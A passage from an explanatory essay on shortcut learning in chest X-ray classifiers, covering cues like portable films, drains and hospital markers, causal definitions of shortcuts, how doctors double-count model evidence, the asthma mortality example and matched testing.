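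Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text is encoded in so many places that removing a few heads cannot reveal the shortcut. They may be right, but their results are equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text. They also chose the two extra heads because those heads had a narrow focus, without showing that they responded to text. Further training on 200 films left the original head's behaviour almost unchanged, which they take as a sign that training may entrench the shortcut. But if the head does not affect the diagnosis, training would not be expected to change it either. A more direct test would be to alter the text and check whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with laterality markers.

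### An AI agent that names the features

The AI agent that Fel and colleagues used in repairing a collapsed-lung classifier came closest to finding an unknown cue. It described 120 features and scored each from 0 to 10. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. Here the list had 12,288 features, of which only 64 were active at a time.

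In one version, the agent rated how clearly a feature marked a tube or drain, and 24 features scored at least 8. In the other, it rated whether a feature was a spurious cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features scored at least 8. The researchers derived internal directions from each set, and both captured the drain almost completely (0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete). The agent therefore found the cue without any drain labels.

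However, Fel and colleagues had built the link between drains and disease into the training films, and even the broader instructions mentioned medical equipment. Drains are also a well-known shortcut that probably appears in a language model's training data. The result is best described as recovering a planted cue unaided, which OSCAR cannot do.

The heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders on the agent's list are more interesting because nobody planted them. But a feature can differ between sick and healthy patients without affecting the classifier, and Fel and colleagues did not test these cues one by one. Correcting for several directions worked better than correcting for one, which could mean that the classifier relied on some of the extra cues. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that drains could also take up several directions by themselves, because they vary in side, course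 and position. Rescoring individual films with the leads or borders removed would help to distinguish these explanations.

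## Which cues carry medical information

The AI agent that listed features for the collapsed-lung classifier had to rate each one as evidence of disease or as spurious. This is a medical judgement, and it is harder for pneumonia because many cues are neither as clearly a sign of disease as a white patch in the lung nor as clearly spurious as a letter in the corner of the image. It helps to ask whether the cue's association with pneumonia holds at other hospitals, and whether the cue gives the doctor any new information about this patient's lungs.

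| Kind of cue | Examples | Does the association hold at other hospitals? | Is it new to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the lung | Consolidation | Mostly | Often; the doctor ordered the film to look for them |
| Traces of care | Portable film, chest drain, heart-monitor leads | Where hospitals treat patients alike | No; the staff made these decisions |
| Patient traits | Age, sex | Broadly, for age | No; they are in the record |
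| Artefacts of data collection | Marker style, inverted greyscale, image source | No | No, and they say nothing about the lungs |

An enlarged heart is hard to place in the table. It is a real finding that the doctor may not already know about, but it gives information about the heart rather than about pneumonia.

Recent models still rely on signs that a patient has received care. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, a 2026 study, examined which visual concepts drive these models' answers. When a model was asked to separate normal from abnormal X-rays from Stanford, one of the most influential concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Their presence shows that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

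Patient traits are usually considered more stable than treatment patterns. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes a method that treats age, sex and family history as constant across hospitals, but treatment patterns as variable, provided that the hospitals have similar patients. Hospitals often don't meet that condition. Mount Sinai's patients, for example, were much older than NIH's.

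### A definition based on causal paths

Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Makar and colleagues describe shortcuts as "easy-to-represent but unstable associations", which combines how training works with what happens at other hospitals. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, leave training out and define shortcuts by the causal graph alone. They sort features by the open paths that connect them to the disease:

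- A non-shortcut feature is connected to the disease only through open paths that are conserved between the training and deployment settings.
- A shortcut feature is connected through at least one open path that is not conserved.
- An irrelevant feature, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the disease in the training data.

A path is a chain of arrows, which can point in either direction. An open path carries a statistical association between the variables at its ends. Holding fixed a variable in the middle of a path usually closes it. For example, comparing patients within one hospital closes the path that runs through the hospital.

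The exception is a variable that two arrows point to. Pneumonia and a broken rib can both lead to a chest film. The path between them through the film is closed in the general population but open among people who have had a film, because a patient without pneumonia must have had another reason for it, such as a broken rib. Choosing which patients enter an archive can therefore create an association.

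Bellamy and colleagues illustrate their definition with a COVID-19 model trained at four hospitals. These hospitals print different watermarks and treat different shares of COVID-19 patients, so the watermark predicts the disease. A fifth hospital prints no watermark, so that connection doesn't exist there. Lung opacity is connected to the disease at all five hospitals.

Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people intend to use the model. A watermark is a shortcut for a model that will be used at the fifth hospital, but not for one that will stay at the original four under unchanged conditions. So no one can tell from the training data alone which features are shortcuts. Bellamy and colleagues want experts to identify shortcuts and remove them before training, for instance by cropping out the watermarks. They concede that a scanner's signature can be invisible.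 Cropping may also achieve little, since the networks that recognised an archive did so from cropped films.

Bellamy and colleagues call their scheme qualitative because they do not say how similar a path must be to count as conserved. The lack of a threshold matters even for consolidation. Pneumonia whitens the lung on an X-ray by the same mechanism in every setting, but many intensive-care patients have white lungs from heart failure, so a white patch is weaker evidence of pneumonia there than in an outpatient clinic.

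The portable film is harder to classify. Pneumonia can cause symptoms so severe that the patient is X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. If every hospital that will use the model X-rays its sickest patients this way, the link holds at all of them, and the portable film belongs in the same class as consolidation. If those hospitals include Stanford, where the pneumonia label was less common on AP films, the portable film is a shortcut. The classification doesn't depend on whether the cue would help a doctor.

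A more mathematical definition has the same gap. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing algorithms automatically, divides a predictor's input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but not during deployment.

This describes the case in which the hospital mark was right on 95% of films and the lung sign on only 80%. It does not cover the case in which the lung sign was always right, where gradient descent still gave the mark weight although it added no information even in training. It also does not exclude the use of a portable X-ray machine as a cue, which adds information beyond what the lungs show wherever patients imaged at the bedside have more pneumonia.

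The definition is more useful to a doctor if we replace the core feature with everything the doctor already knows. The doctor should then learn almost nothing new, at any hospital, from the fact that a film is portable.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In 2018, Zech and colleagues argued that a pneumonia network could learn to score portable films higher, and that models that exploit such common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". Zech's essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* explains that doctors order a portable film because the patient is too ill to get up and they want to know whether the lungs show pneumonia. So a model that responds to the portable film is repeating the doctor's own judgement.

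The harm comes when the doctor mistakes that judgement for a second opinion. Suppose that 10% of all patients who have a chest film have pneumonia, and that a doctor puts a bedside patient at 40% before seeing the film. The model returns 40% for every portable film, whatever the lungs look like. A doctor who takes this as fresh evidence against the 10% base rate would reason as follows:

- The doctor's own odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67.
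- The model has apparently raised the odds from 0.10/0.90 to 0.40/0.60, a factor of 6.
- The combined odds are 0.67 × 6, or 4, which is a probability of 80%.

The estimate has doubled without any evidence from the lungs. It should have stayed at 40%, because the model would have returned the same number for any patient X-rayed at the bedside.

Patients who can stand face the opposite error. If a fifth of the films are portable, an overall rate of 10% implies a rate of 2.5% among the other patients. A doctor who already estimates 2.5% and treats the model's 2.5% as new evidence will lower the estimate to 0.6%. The doctor could then send home someone who walked in with early pneumonia.

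The formula for a rule that uses only the group gives this model an AUC of 0.83 at every hospital with the same rates and practice, compared with CheXNet's 0.768. No external test at such hospitals would reveal that the model relies on the group.

Real models probably use both kinds of evidence. Suppose a better model correctly combines the projection with the appearance of the lungs and returns 60% for one bedside patient. If the doctor's 40% came only from knowing that the patient was in bed, the right answer is 60%. A doctor who treated the model's output as independent evidence would get 90%. To avoid this, the doctor would have to know that the model's usual score for a portable film is 40% and count only the rise above it.

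Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, state the general principle. Let *v* be the largest reduction in expected loss that a piece of information allows, *H* what the human knows and *A* the model's output. The model is then worth

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

to that person. For the model that responds only to portable films, *v(A)* is well above zero and *v(A | H)* is zero. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two can take any value from zero upwards, so a model's accuracy by itself does not determine how much it will help a doctor.

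### Whether radiologists make this mistake

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 radiologists combine a model's predictions with their own, using cases from 324 Stanford patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw a CheXpert model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists on two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

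The model had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the model was uncertain. The explanation that best fit the radiologists' answers was that they wrongly treated the model's evidence as independent of their own and gave it too little weight.

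These errors partly offset each other. If the doctor in the example gave the model's evidence half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, the factor of 6 would shrink to 2.4 and the estimate would rise to 62% instead of 80%.

The study does not show that shortcuts caused the double counting. Two readers of the same film will have overlapping findings even if both look only at the lungs, because they see the same white patch. A model that relies on the lungs may still detect a patch the doctor missed, but one that relies on the word "PORTABLE" gives the ward no new information.

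Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, simulated the problem with hip X-rays. They combined a network's fracture score with facts such as age and a recent fall. Treating the two as independent gave an AUC of 0.84, and a model that accounted for their overlap gave 0.86. When they added hospital data, such as the scanner and the department, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These small losses understate the problem, because double counting mainly makes probabilities too extreme and the AUC measures only their order.

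### Asthma and the risk of dying

A correlation can be real, stable and new to the doctor, and still lead to the wrong treatment. The best-known example, which did not involve images, comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

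*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors considered the asthmatics to be in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate. The project chose logistic regression over neural networks. The regression had learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could inspect.

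Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate model to records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can examine each one. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

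Suppose that 8% of asthmatics die when they receive intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 8% is correct under current practice, and a test at any hospital with the same practice will confirm it. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send asthmatics home, they lose the intensive care and their death rate rises to 25%.

The definition of Bellamy and colleagues fits this case well if the hospital's new practice counts as a deployment setting. In the training data, asthma led to intensive care, which helped patients survive, but this link disappears once doctors act on the model. An ordinary external test would miss the change because it uses records from patients treated without the model. The chest drain poses a similar problem because its link to collapsed lung doesn't hold in patients who haven't been treated yet.

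Intensive care may not be the whole explanation. In a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana added that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. A Spanish study, *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019*, found that among women with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, those who also had asthma were less likely to die in hospital after pneumonia. Its proposed explanations include milder illness on admission and selection bias.

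*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers severe sepsis rather than pneumonia. Patients with stable asthma had a 35% lower hazard of dying within 28 days after adjustment for other factors (95% interval 3% to 56%). All of these patients were critically ill, so easier access to intensive care is unlikely to explain the difference.

If patients with asthma arrive at the hospital earlier and less ill, some of their lower risk would remain under a different admission policy. The correlation alone cannot show how much, and a hospital that overestimated the amount could send home patients who would die without hospital care.

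Caruana and colleagues can delete the asthma curve from their model or redraw it by hand. But a model retrained without the asthma feature could recover part of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in their data. A neural network that classifies X-rays has no separate curve to delete.

### The case for using context

A rule that allowed a model to use only the lungs would hold it to a stricter standard than radiologists, who also use the patient's clinical history. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing that history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. To show how it can help, they give the example of a white area that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one the doctor has to consider cancer more seriously.

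Age is a real risk factor for pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues spent much of their study preventing networks from exploiting age, but they accept that a correlation that holds across populations can be worth learning. Suppose 12% of X-rayed patients over 65 have pneumonia, compared with 4% of younger ones. The overall rate will be 6.4% at a hospital where 30% of patients are over 65, and 9.6% at one where 70% are. A model that ignores age cannot account for this difference.

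The same reasoning applies to the hospital itself. If two films show the same lung changes, and those changes multiply the odds of pneumonia by 5, the probability of pneumonia is 72% at Mount Sinai, where the recorded rate is 34.2%, but 6% at NIH, where it is 1.2%. If those rates reflected real differences between the patients, a model would need to account for the hospital to get both probabilities right. A model that uses local patterns can also rank a hospital's own patients better. Stanford's standard classifier, for example, outscored the adversarial one on Stanford's patients.

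There is also evidence that causal features do not always generalize better. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, examined 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome and found that models trained on them did not perform better in new settings. The published version of the paper is titled *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

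The result applies only loosely to X-rays, because Nastl and Hardt used tabular data rather than images, and their causal features are causes of the outcome, whereas consolidation is an effect of pneumonia. It is still a good reason to test whether a model that ignores context is more robust, rather than assume it.

Whether context helps depends largely on who uses the output. Badgeley and colleagues argue that software acting alone can benefit from patient and hospital information, and that it does not matter whether anyone knows the software is using it. The second claim goes too far, because a hospital that replaced its scanners would want to know. But they are right that software acting alone has no doctor whose knowledge it could duplicate. When software advises a doctor who has the patient's record open, its hidden use of context leads the doctor to count the same information twice.

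They suggest giving the model the context as separate inputs and showing how much each contributes. A doctor could then see that 40% came from the patient being in bed and that the lungs added nothing. This is better than forbidding context, but it may not fully work. A network that receives the patient's age as a number can still estimate age from the film, and part of the effect of age would then be attributed to the image.

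### Telling a new sign from a shortcut

Some cues that doctors do not recognise could be real signs of disease. Networks can determine a patient's sex from a chest film almost perfectly and race with high accuracy, so they detect patterns that radiologists do not normally use. One such pattern might be a change in lung texture that appears before a visible consolidation. Rejecting every unfamiliar cue would discard signs like this. Predictive value alone is still not enough to accept a cue, because features that only identify the scanner can also predict pneumonia.

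A matched test is the most practical way to start. Badgeley and colleagues trained a hip-fracture model on 17,587 films, then tested it on sets of films in which the patients with and without fractures were increasingly similar.

| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.78 |
| Random sample, half with fractures | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
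| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital data | 0.52 |

When patients were matched on every recorded variable, the model predicted fractures no better than chance. Hospital data alone had predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve this. Matching only on age and sex would have revealed almost none of the model's dependence on the other variables.

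When the researchers ran the same kind of matched test on another group's hip-fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint and was trained on many more fractures. A model can therefore still perform well on a matched test, although the comparison is not quite even because the other group had recorded fewer variables to match on.

Matching also comes close to the question the doctor needs answered. In an emergency department, the doctor already knows that the patient is old, has fallen and is in pain, and wants to know whether the hip is broken. The equivalent for pneumonia would be to compare patients from the same ward with the same scanner, projection, age and symptoms. A model that still ranked those with pneumonia higher would be adding to what the doctor already knows.

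A candidate sign of pneumonia could still be a non-medical cue that nobody recorded, so it needs further evidence. In repeated X-rays of the same patient on the same machine, it should appear as the infection develops and fade as the infection clears. CT should show a change in the corresponding part of the lung. Editing only that feature in the X-ray should change the model's score, while an edit of the same size elsewhere should not.

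A sign of pneumonia should also remain informative when hospital practice changes. If the fixed X-ray room closes for repairs for a few weeks, patients who could have walked there will have portable films instead. A model that relies on the projection will then predict pneumonia in more of them, while a model that relies on the appearance of the lungs will not.

In records of patient outcomes, the shape of a risk curve can also reveal the effects of treatment. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes sudden jumps in pneumonia mortality as a blood measure of kidney function rises. The underlying risk probably increases smoothly, so a jump suggests that doctors start treating patients differently at that level. A curve that falls where the illness should be getting worse may also reflect a change in treatment.

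The design that Agarwal and colleagues used could test whether a tool that advises doctors actually helps them. Radiologists would get the film and the full history for every case, plus the model's output for a random half, and their accuracy would be measured against a reference such as CT. A model that had only learned which patients were too ill to stand would leave their accuracy unchanged or make it worse.
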